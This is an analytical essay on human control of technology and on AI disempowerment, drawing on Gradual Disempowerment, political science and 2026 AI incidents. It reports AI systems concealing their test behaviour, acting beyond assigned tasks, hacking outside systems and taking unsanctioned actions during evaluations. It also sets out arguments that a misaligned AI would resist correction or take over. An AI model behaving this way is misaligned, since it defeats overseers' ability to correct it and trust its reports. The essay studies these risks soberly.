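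In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made such work a specific crime. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of those allowed exceptions.

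Governments wanted to prevent the birth of cloned or gene-edited children, and so far almost none have been born. They achieved this without a worldwide treaty, but the temptation was small. Cloning animals often fails, most couples can have children in other ways, and a few cloned babies wouldn't make any country richer or stronger. Reliable editing for intelligence would be harder to prevent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that it could start an arms race between parents. In 2025 American start-ups were already raising money for research on editing embryos.

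### Restraint on AI in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to hide what it had and hadn't done during tests, and had taken actions outside its assigned tasks without asking permission.

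A single company made this decision to keep one model from customers until it had fixed the faults, and it succeeded despite intense competition. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and argues that competitors might exploit the delay. The decision is therefore evidence that a leading company can sometimes hold back by itself.

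But it was a small act of restraint. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. Customers could also keep using the earlier GPT-6 Astra, even though, as Jackson points out, the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI delayed a product by weeks, which is closer to fixing a safety fault before a launch than to a society refusing a technology.

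The two largest school districts in the United States refused more. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reports that in September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Public authorities made these decisions, and no rival could easily punish them for refusing. It is too early to know how well the bans will work. Schools can control what pupils do in class but have much less control over homework. They also have to decide what counts as generative AI when ordinary search engines and word processors include it.

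The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 had the widest membership of the three. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers among them promised to disclose known risks and build ways of shutting down models "within their control", even during training and internal use. All the signatories promised to work towards common evaluation methods and share information about serious incidents.

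The Paris Call's goal is the "safe adoption" of AI, so it doesn't ask anyone to refuse the technology. It has no deadlines or penalties. The signatories commit to safety standards backed by independent evaluation, but the developers' promise to support such evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, didn't require anyone to cut CFCs either, but the Montreal Protocol, which did, followed two years later. The Paris Call so far only states what its signatories intend, and nobody can yet say that it has steered AI development.

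### When steering has worked

The historical cases refute the claim that nobody has ever steered a technology. In each case people limited one product, weapon or kind of experiment, so the cases don't show that anyone has steered technology as a whole. Garfinkel could still be right that no generation has chosen the long-run course of history. But the baseline of human control over particular technologies is well above zero, and higher for some than for others.

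Four conditions recur in the cases that went well: few producers, visible harm, acceptable substitutes and some means of verification.

| Technology | Few producers? | Visible harm? | Substitutes? | Verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes, licensed gunsmiths | Yes, after decades of civil war | Swords and bows, with no foreign war to fight | Registers of guns in villages |
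| Recombinant DNA | Yes, a small group of laboratories | No, only feared | Safer experiments | Weak, mostly colleagues and funding agencies |
| CFCs | Yes, a few chemical companies | Yes, once scientists found the ozone hole | Yes, within a few years | Strong, from trade records and air samples |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, because bomb material is hard to make | Yes, from Hiroshima onwards | Partly, through a powerful ally's protection | Fairly strong, with some serious failures |
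| Nuclear power | Yes, a few large operators | Yes, after accidents | Yes, at a price | Easy, since nobody can hide a running power station for long |
| Cloned or edited children | No, many clinics could attempt it | Partly, from failures in animals | Yes, including ordinary fertility treatment | Weak, as He's experiment showed |
| The most advanced AI | Yes at first, but others can copy some models | Partly, from incidents and tests | Sometimes | Weak |

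No single condition seems to be essential. In 1974, scientists paused their DNA experiments before anyone was harmed, though only for a few months. Verification probably matters most where rivalry is strong. A biologist who joined the pause risked losing a discovery, but a state that gave up nuclear weapons while its enemy secretly built them could lose a war. Six chosen cases can't prove this, but it fits Dafoe's view that competition limits what any one state can refuse.

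AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run the model, and people can remove its safeguards. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged this danger.

The harm is only partly visible. Jackson notes that OpenAI's agents gained access to medical data held by the Australian government, and that officials apparently didn't hear about it from the company for weeks. Incidents like this have drawn attention, but nobody has found an equivalent of the ozone hole, a single measurement that most governments accept as proof of a common danger. If the worst harm came from a system that nobody could stop, people would see it too late to prevent it.

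Whether a technology has a substitute depends on who is choosing. A hospital that wants help reading scans may do just as well with a narrow system as with a general one. A company that wants the best model on the market, or an army that wants to outpace its enemy, has no obvious substitute. Maas adds that a single country or company could hold back more easily when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain pay-off and earned nothing along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell something at almost every stage of development.

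Rules also need a clear target. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies whose single name covers many different activities, which makes it easy for lawmakers to ban too much or too little. The school districts had to start from a much vaguer category than diplomats negotiating over CFCs, who could name the molecules.

AI compares worst with CFCs and bombs on verification. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector outside the building can't see whether the computers are training a dangerous model or serving a harmless one. A company can also keep using a shelved model internally. Jackson complains that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it will improve the model's safety without further breaches. Inspectors with access to the computers and their records could check much more, but governments would first have to agree to let them in.

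Collingridge's advice applies without any such agreement. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can normally withdraw it, as long as its shutdown controls work, but once it publishes the weights it can't get every copy back. A government office that replaces its staff with an AI system can reverse the decision within weeks if it keeps enough people who know how to do the work. If it lets them all go, it may need years to train new ones.

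## Human influence that needs no controller

People who don't control a government still have some influence over what it does, because it needs their cooperation. Officials can delay an order they think is wrong, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers can hide their income. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, takes this kind of influence as its baseline. It assumes that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people at present and respond to what people do, but not that anyone is in command of them.

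Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures respond to human action and broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI reduces the need for human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
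4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one system can worsen drift in another, as when a company turns its profits into political influence and the influence into more profits.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

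Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, whether the system is an AI model or a national economy. They don't claim that today's systems are just or satisfy everyone. Most of their argument depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of these systems to serve people because they need people's work and participation. They say implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

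### A cup of coffee

In a rich country, almost anyone with a job can buy a cup of coffee. Kulveit and colleagues point out that supplying it takes farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom act out of self-interest. Nobody runs the whole arrangement. It serves customers because they have money to spend, which comes mainly from being paid to work.

The same is true of the economy as a whole. By their figures, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and pay for labour is about 60%. The two figures overlap because one measures what people spend and the other what they earn. If AI systems did most people's jobs for less, many customers could no longer afford coffee, and companies would turn to whatever the remaining buyers wanted, without anyone having to decide to stop serving coffee drinkers.

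People also steer the economy on purpose, through boycotts, strikes, donations and the choice of where to work. These explicit methods often depend on the implicit one. For example, a strike hurts an employer only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Culture depends on people too. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AI systems could pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

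People could also keep their jobs and still lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI systems whose work expresses different values than people's work would without AI. If such teams were more efficient, they could replace people working alone, and much of the economy's work would gradually come to reflect values that people didn't hold.

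The objection that nobody was ever in charge does little to weaken this account. Garfinkel and Lee deny that anyone chose the course of history or technology, and Kulveit and colleagues can agree. Coffee drinkers never controlled the coffee trade, but they would still lose something if it stopped responding to them. This account uses the first of the four baselines, what people had.

The account also fits Dafoe's view that competition drives the adoption of technology. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed the people's money and military service. Rivalry between states then gave governments a reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights. If a country's wealth and strength came from machines instead of citizens, the same rivalry would give its government a reason to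 spend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study by MacInnes and others: under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

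Suppose people direct $90 of every $100 spent in an economy. Later the economy is 50 times as large, and people have three times as much to spend, or $270 out of $5,000. They are richer, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to about 5%. If AI-run companies then bid up the prices of land, energy and food to four times their old level, the $270 buys only what $67.50 used to buy, and people are poorer than when they started despite their higher incomes.

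Their cultural example of relative disempowerment is many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but those cultures are marginal within the surrounding countries.

Many people might accept relative disempowerment if it made them rich. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. Here they switch baselines and measure the loss against what people could have had.

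### Slavery, empire and dictatorship

A dairy farmer feeds the cows because the farm needs their milk, but the cows have no say in how the farm is run. If people have influence over a system because it needs them, they should have had some even under the rulers who treated them worst.

Powerful people have often brutalized those whose work they depended on. In 1860 slaveholders in the United States held nearly 4 million people, and the cotton economy depended on their labour. That gave the slaveholders a strong reason to hunt down anyone who escaped. Sugar planters in the Caribbean also depended on enslaved people, yet deaths outnumbered births on many plantations, and planters bought new captives to replace the dead. King Leopold II of Belgium needed villagers to gather rubber in the Congo, so his agents took hostages to make them do it. The Soviet Union needed its peasants' grain, and in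 1932 and 1933 it seized so much that millions starved.

Economies and states in these places were not aligned with most people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have produced results people now consider abhorrent, but argue that even the worst of them relied on people. This reliance, they say, gave people some influence and meant that a system would eventually collapse if it failed to support basic human needs.

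There is good evidence that enslaved people kept some influence. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where they made up about nine-tenths of the population, they revolted in 1791 and had founded Haiti by 1804. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of people escaped from slavery, depriving the Confederacy of their labor. Many of the men joined the Union army, in which roughly 180,000 Black soldiers served.

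The claim about eventual collapse is weaker. Slavery lasted more than three centuries in Brazil, and the Soviet state outlived the famine by nearly sixty years. A limit that takes generations to work does little for the people who die in the meantime, but it is still better than no limit. People might have no limit to protect them under a ruler who could grow food, run factories and put down revolts without them.

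Rulers' dependence on people's work seems to help those people mainly when they can withhold it and their rulers can't easily replace or coerce them. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, wages in England rose despite laws meant to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Governments can also respond to dependence by teaching obedience. Agustina Paglayan argues that they often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts for this purpose, although Kulveit and colleagues cite her work on the origins of public schools as evidence that states invest in people they need.

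The baseline varies greatly between times and places. The first claim is fairly convincing for workers in a rich democracy today, but it would have been false for most people on a sugar plantation. People whose work gives them little influence have less of it to lose to AI.

### How much votes count

Political scientists have tried to measure how much influence people have through voting and public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

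When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens, the affluent and interest groups separately, support from each group was associated with a higher chance of policy change. When they put all three into one statistical model, the effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

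The word "independent" matters because middle-income and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things, so average citizens often got the policies they favoured whether or not anyone listened to them. Gilens (2015) argues in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what one wants this way isn't the same as having influence.

Critics answered that the two groups seldom disagreed, and that when they did, the affluent didn't win much more often. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found majorities of the two groups on opposite sides in only 185 cases. The affluent got their way in 53% of these, not significantly more than half. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, looked at the policies behind Gilens's claim that the affluent were twice as likely to get what they strongly favoured. If middle-income Americans had done equally well, only about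 20 outcomes would have changed, or 1.1% of all the proposals.

Bashir (2015) criticised the statistical model. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and the model still found almost none in more than 20% of his trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95% of the artificial datasets and that the rest were unrepresentative. Without that filter and a second step that shrank the effects, fewer than 1% of trials gave the misleading result. Gilens's reply answers the simulation but not Bashir's simpler count, in which changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favoured by the same proportion of the affluent.

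A newer criticism concerns an earlier method of Gilens's, which looked only at policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose 70% of the rich and 30% of the poor favour a tax cut, while 30% of the rich and 70% of the poor favour higher benefits. Suppose also that Congress gives both groups equal weight, so each proposal should have a 50% chance of passing. But tax cuts are easier to pass for some unrelated reason, so the tax cut has a 60% chance and the benefits increase has a 40% chance. Someone comparing the two would see the chance of success rise with support among the rich and fall with support among the poor, and would wrongly conclude that only the rich had influence.

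*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that something like this could have happened in Gilens's data. Enns simulated a world in which policy responded equally to the poor and the affluent. On the simulated data, Gilens's method gave an effect of about zero for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. After a correction, the estimates from the real data were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

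That doesn't prove the poor have influence. Enns also simulated a world in which policymakers ignored one of the two groups, and the corrected method still showed policymakers responding to both. The groups' opinions are too similar for these data to separate their influence. When Enns treated the public as a whole, its opinion predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did.

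None of this measures the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that rich people still seemed to him to rule, in the sense that they have far more influence than others. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) provide some evidence for this. After the Supreme Court loosened limits on political spending in *Citizens United* (2010), the top 1% of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions, and legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy.

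Average Americans probably have some explicit influence, but nobody knows how much. If Gilens and Page are right, average Americans get what they want largely because better-off people want it too. AI could weaken that protection. The teachers in Bakersfield and a middle-income clerk share many interests because they all live on wages. They might share fewer with people who lived on the profits of AI systems.

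### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little money from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI to a rentier state, which is funded by outside income, usually from oil. They argue that people who pay no taxes become less involved in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal.

The evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. This fits the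 theory, which is about money that reaches the government. But several of the best-known rentier states were monarchies before they had oil, so oil can't have ended democracy there.

Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It is only a partial counterexample, because it taxes its workers heavily and so still needs them. But its history suggests that institutions established before the money arrives can survive it, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies now.

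*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, takes the comparison further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Many Venezuelans are very poor, but the claim is wrong about Saudis and Omanis, whose governments spend oil money on public jobs and free health care. Saudis and Omanis are better examples of relative disempowerment, since they live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Their rulers still need them to stay calm. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in extra spending.

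Qatar shows that people can have little influence over a country that depends on them. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do almost all the work in private companies, but they can't vote and have very little chance of becoming citizens. The country couldn't function without foreign workers as a group, but employers can usually replace any one of them with another.

Comparisons with oil states may also understate future risks. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production by more than half, and the following February the army stopped defending the shah's government. Despite his enormous oil wealth, the shah still needed people to pump the oil and defend his government. A government with capable enough AI systems and robots might not need people for either task.

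### Has labour's share been stable?

If people have influence because economies need their work, labour's share of national income should give a rough idea of how much influence they have. Kulveit and colleagues say that this share has stayed at around 60% of GDP in the US for over a century. The Penn World Table data they cite go back only to 1950 and show a decline of a few percentage points since the 1970s.

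Another official measure, labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming, has fallen further. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but by the third quarter of 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This level isn't directly comparable with the 60% of GDP, because the two measures cover different parts of the economy. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "remarkably stable" no longer describes the trend well.

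Most of this decline came before companies widely adopted generative AI. Economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few very profitable companies, and changes in how statisticians count income. The decline shows that labour's share can fall substantially without people's influence collapsing, but not what would happen if the share approached zero.

Consumer spending moved in the opposite direction, rising from about 60% of GDP in the 1960s to about 68% in recent years. People can spend money from pensions, investments and government benefits as well as wages, so they could remain important as customers even after their work stopped being important. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if most people lived on government payments, the state would have economic power over them just when it no longer needed their taxes.

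### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this leave out how societies would react. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues bring in economics, politics and culture but use them superficially, so their account remains technologically deterministic. The complaint is that they extend current technical and economic trends while assuming that people's attitudes stay much the same, not that they openly believe in determinism. As a result, every feedback in the scenario makes things worse.

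Beliefs alone can change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička says, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act before it does. The paper calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", in which society reacts so strongly to the expected arrival of transformative AI that the reaction changes the course of AI.

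Jedlička also finds it unlikely that people would lose power without serious resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom because of it. People might also be divided over AI in their private lives, with some becoming attached to AI companions or carers and others resenting machines that told them what to do.

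Finally, Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, since they call the eventual disempowerment "global and permanent". He expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846.

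These are good reasons to doubt any single forecast, but the charge of determinism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", for several reasons. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Schools and employers may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep people in those jobs. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. In this account, as in Dafoe's theory, the pressure comes largely from people competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues think regulation, taxes on AI and changes in culture could reduce it.

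Jedlička's argument about conflict is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes, protests and revolution mainly to explain why these would stop working. They suggest, for example, that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent unrest. That may be true one day, but they say little about the years before then, when the state would still need human police officers and engineers.

Those years could decide the outcome, because resistance works best while people's work is still needed. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios conceded partly because they couldn't yet make films and television without writers. The Luddites had much less leverage, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička's social singularity might prevent gradual disempowerment if it came early, but if people waited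 until AI could do most jobs, they would have lost one of their best means of resisting it.

Different rates of adoption would help only if the slower countries could sustain their slower pace. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI to protect their people could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in states where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps and say that success depends on international coordination. The problem is serious for armies and export industries but less so for schools and courts, where a country can keep people in charge without giving its rivals much of an advantage.

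Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. In an earlier online discussion, one of them answered a related objection, that human shareholders would still own the AI systems and could change what the systems did, so AI would concentrate power in a few people's hands without taking it from humanity as a whole. The co-author replied that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that much of the harm would come from competition between companies. A chief executive who noticed the harm could change one company but not the whole industry. If the objection is right about ownership, most people could still lose the influence their work gives them, but to other people.

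## Which kinds of control AI threatens in a new way

People lost influence to other people long before anyone built an AI agent, and some people had also lost control of markets, companies, government offices and weapons. AI threatens control in a new way only where it could take away control that people kept in these older cases.

### Four earlier cases

Barrett and colleagues point out that linked control systems can be dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as intended. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent at one point. The official investigation put much of the blame on an investment fund's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever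 the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made the market look busier, so the fund's program sold even faster. Economists have disputed how much this one order mattered, but the explanation doesn't require any program to have malfunctioned.

A five-second automatic pause at the futures exchange helped stop the fall. Exchanges then cancelled the most absurd trades, and within weeks regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. The new pauses gave exchanges and regulators slightly more control than they had before they lost it for a few minutes.

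Bureaucracies can resist correction for much longer. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system, Horizon, that wrongly showed money missing from local branches. Managers believed the software over the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of those people in cases that relied on its figures. Parliament didn't quash most of the convictions until 2024. Corporations can resist correction just as strongly. American cigarette makers disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades after scientists had established it.

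Governments have kept fairly tight control of their nuclear weapons, but there have been narrow escapes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and nobody can call it back.

All of these would count as losses of control, or near misses, under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where control means setting goals and reliably achieving them. Chin and colleagues accept this, saying that the potential for such losses has "existed for a long time" and that AI far below superintelligence can cause them. On their account, a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook lacks the control that matters, since people care about eating and not about commanding crops.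 They also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a faulty ordering system emptied the supermarkets, shoppers would lose control of their food supply, though the software would have gained no power.

A definition this broad is useful for anyone who has to keep supermarkets stocked. But it covers a bad cook, a flash crash and an AI takeover alike, so it can't show what is special about the takeover. To see that, we have to compare each kind of control with the past separately.

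| Kind of control | Baseline | Did the earlier cases already lack it? | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a system | People can usually direct, correct and stop their machines, with occasional failures | Partly. The market escaped for minutes, and some organisations resisted correction for years | A machine that might work against correction by its own means |
| Steering of technology | Limited, and better where producers are few and cheating is easy to detect | Largely. Rivalry drove the nuclear arms race, and nobody planned the modern economy | More of the same pressure, and less time to agree on limits |
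| Implicit alignment | Uneven: fairly strong for workers in rich democracies, very weak for enslaved people | No. Every company, government office and army needed people | Institutions that could run without most people's work |
| The chance to regain control | Usually good in the long run, because rulers die, companies fail and people can stop cooperating | Only nuclear war threatened to end it everywhere | A loss that no later generation could reverse |

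AI adds least to the second row, because competition already limited what any one country or company could refuse. So critics who say that humanity never steered technology are disputing the part of the warning that depends least on AI. The other three rows depend on whether AI really differs from a market, a company or a bomb. Writers have proposed four main differences: resistance to correction, replacement of people, speed and permanence.

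### Companies as slow AI

Some writers deny that an uncontrolled AI would differ much from a corporation. In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that the machine Silicon Valley fears, which pursues one goal regardless of the harm to everyone else, closely resembles a technology company. The machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal makes sense. People who run companies do have insight, Chiang wrote, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. The same year, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations slow AIs and compared their pursuit of profit to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

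In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. Both reduce the knowledge of huge numbers of people to something simpler, such as a price or an official category, and both can treat individuals monstrously. Farrell and Shalizi argued that people have lived with such monsters for centuries.

If this is right, humanity handed much of its control to artificial agents, such as companies, before it had computers. Some readers may find that reassuring, since people survived and even prospered, while others may conclude that AI is one more reason to worry about companies.

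The usual reply is that companies are made of people. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, several resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. Employees can also leak documents, strike or testify in court. Even a ruthless company needs its staff and customers to stay alive, so it needs breathable air. Companies also can't make decisions much faster than their managers can think, so regulators who work at the same pace have some hope of keeping up.

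The reply has limits, because having people inside an organisation gives outsiders a way to influence it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Other contractors were willing to do the Pentagon's work, and most people at the Post Office followed procedure for years.

Still, the reply makes the analogy a reason for concern. If companies are hard to correct even when every decision passes through somebody who could object, a company staffed mainly by AI systems would probably be harder to correct. An executive program might lack even the insight that Chiang's executives have but seldom use. The analogy works best as a description of the baseline of human control, which was already low wherever powerful organisations found it profitable to ignore people.

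### Resistance to correction

A company that lobbies against a new law is resisting correction, but it relies on people to write its letters and meet politicians. An AI system might resist without any human help. The argument for expecting this is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps the same goal and has plenty of money and computers. So a system whose goal conflicts with what its makers want has a reason to stop them from changing it, even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death.

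Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that a misaligned AI capable of disempowering humanity would try to do so, because this would help it achieve a large range of misaligned goals. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far more capable than people would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones.

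In *Autonomy*, Wheeler distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous AI". It can mean a machine that generates its own goals or a machine to which people have ceded control in some area, such as a self-driving car. Wheeler starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's three tests of autonomy, each a matter of degree: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose by themselves instead of from an outside design, and how far the agent can examine and change them.

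A large company does quite well on all three tests. It learns from its mistakes, develops habits that nobody designed, and can rewrite its own strategy. Autonomy in Boden's sense is therefore not new with AI. But Wheeler thinks the frightening scenarios also require an agent that can arrive at its own plan of life and revise it from experience. In a company, people supply that capacity, so a machine that had it would be new.

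Critics doubt that there are good grounds for expecting such a machine. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many described AI in human terms, often as a rival. Some linked the danger to consciousness, and one stipulated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues say that such speculation crowds out questions about who owns the infrastructure, what large technology companies want, and what people would do in response.

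This is a fair complaint about papers that depend on machine consciousness. It is weaker against the argument from goals, since a chess program protects its king without knowing what death is. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, so the papers they found predate the events that have since become the main evidence on the subject.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while the agents were being evaluated by OpenAI (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

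These incidents are evidence only about control of a system. They didn't make any economy less dependent on workers or any country less able to choose its technologies. They also don't prove that the systems had lasting goals of their own. Many AI safety researchers saw them as a failure of alignment, while many security specialists thought the companies had simply neglected basic precautions. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) rejects the idea of rebellion but still thinks the systems pose risks.

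Kapoor and Narayanan agree with parts of both readings. They say that known methods for restricting and monitoring agents would have prevented the best-known of OpenAI's incidents, in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI fell short of the control it could have had, which is a different baseline from the control it did have. But they expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in better methods and use them.

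How much danger today's models pose is a separate question. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models carried a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing.

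Limited capability is a weak kind of control because people can't count on it to last. There are already signs that AI's limits are moving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the models of mid-July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

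People might also fail to notice when the limits no longer protect them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Bridge inspectors don't have this problem, because a bridge doesn't learn what they look for.

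### Replacing people in nearly every role

Earlier machines replaced people in particular jobs. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Tractors and harvesters eliminated most of that work, but factories and offices still needed workers, so people kept some influence. AI would be different if it could do nearly every job, including newly created ones. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on this possibility.

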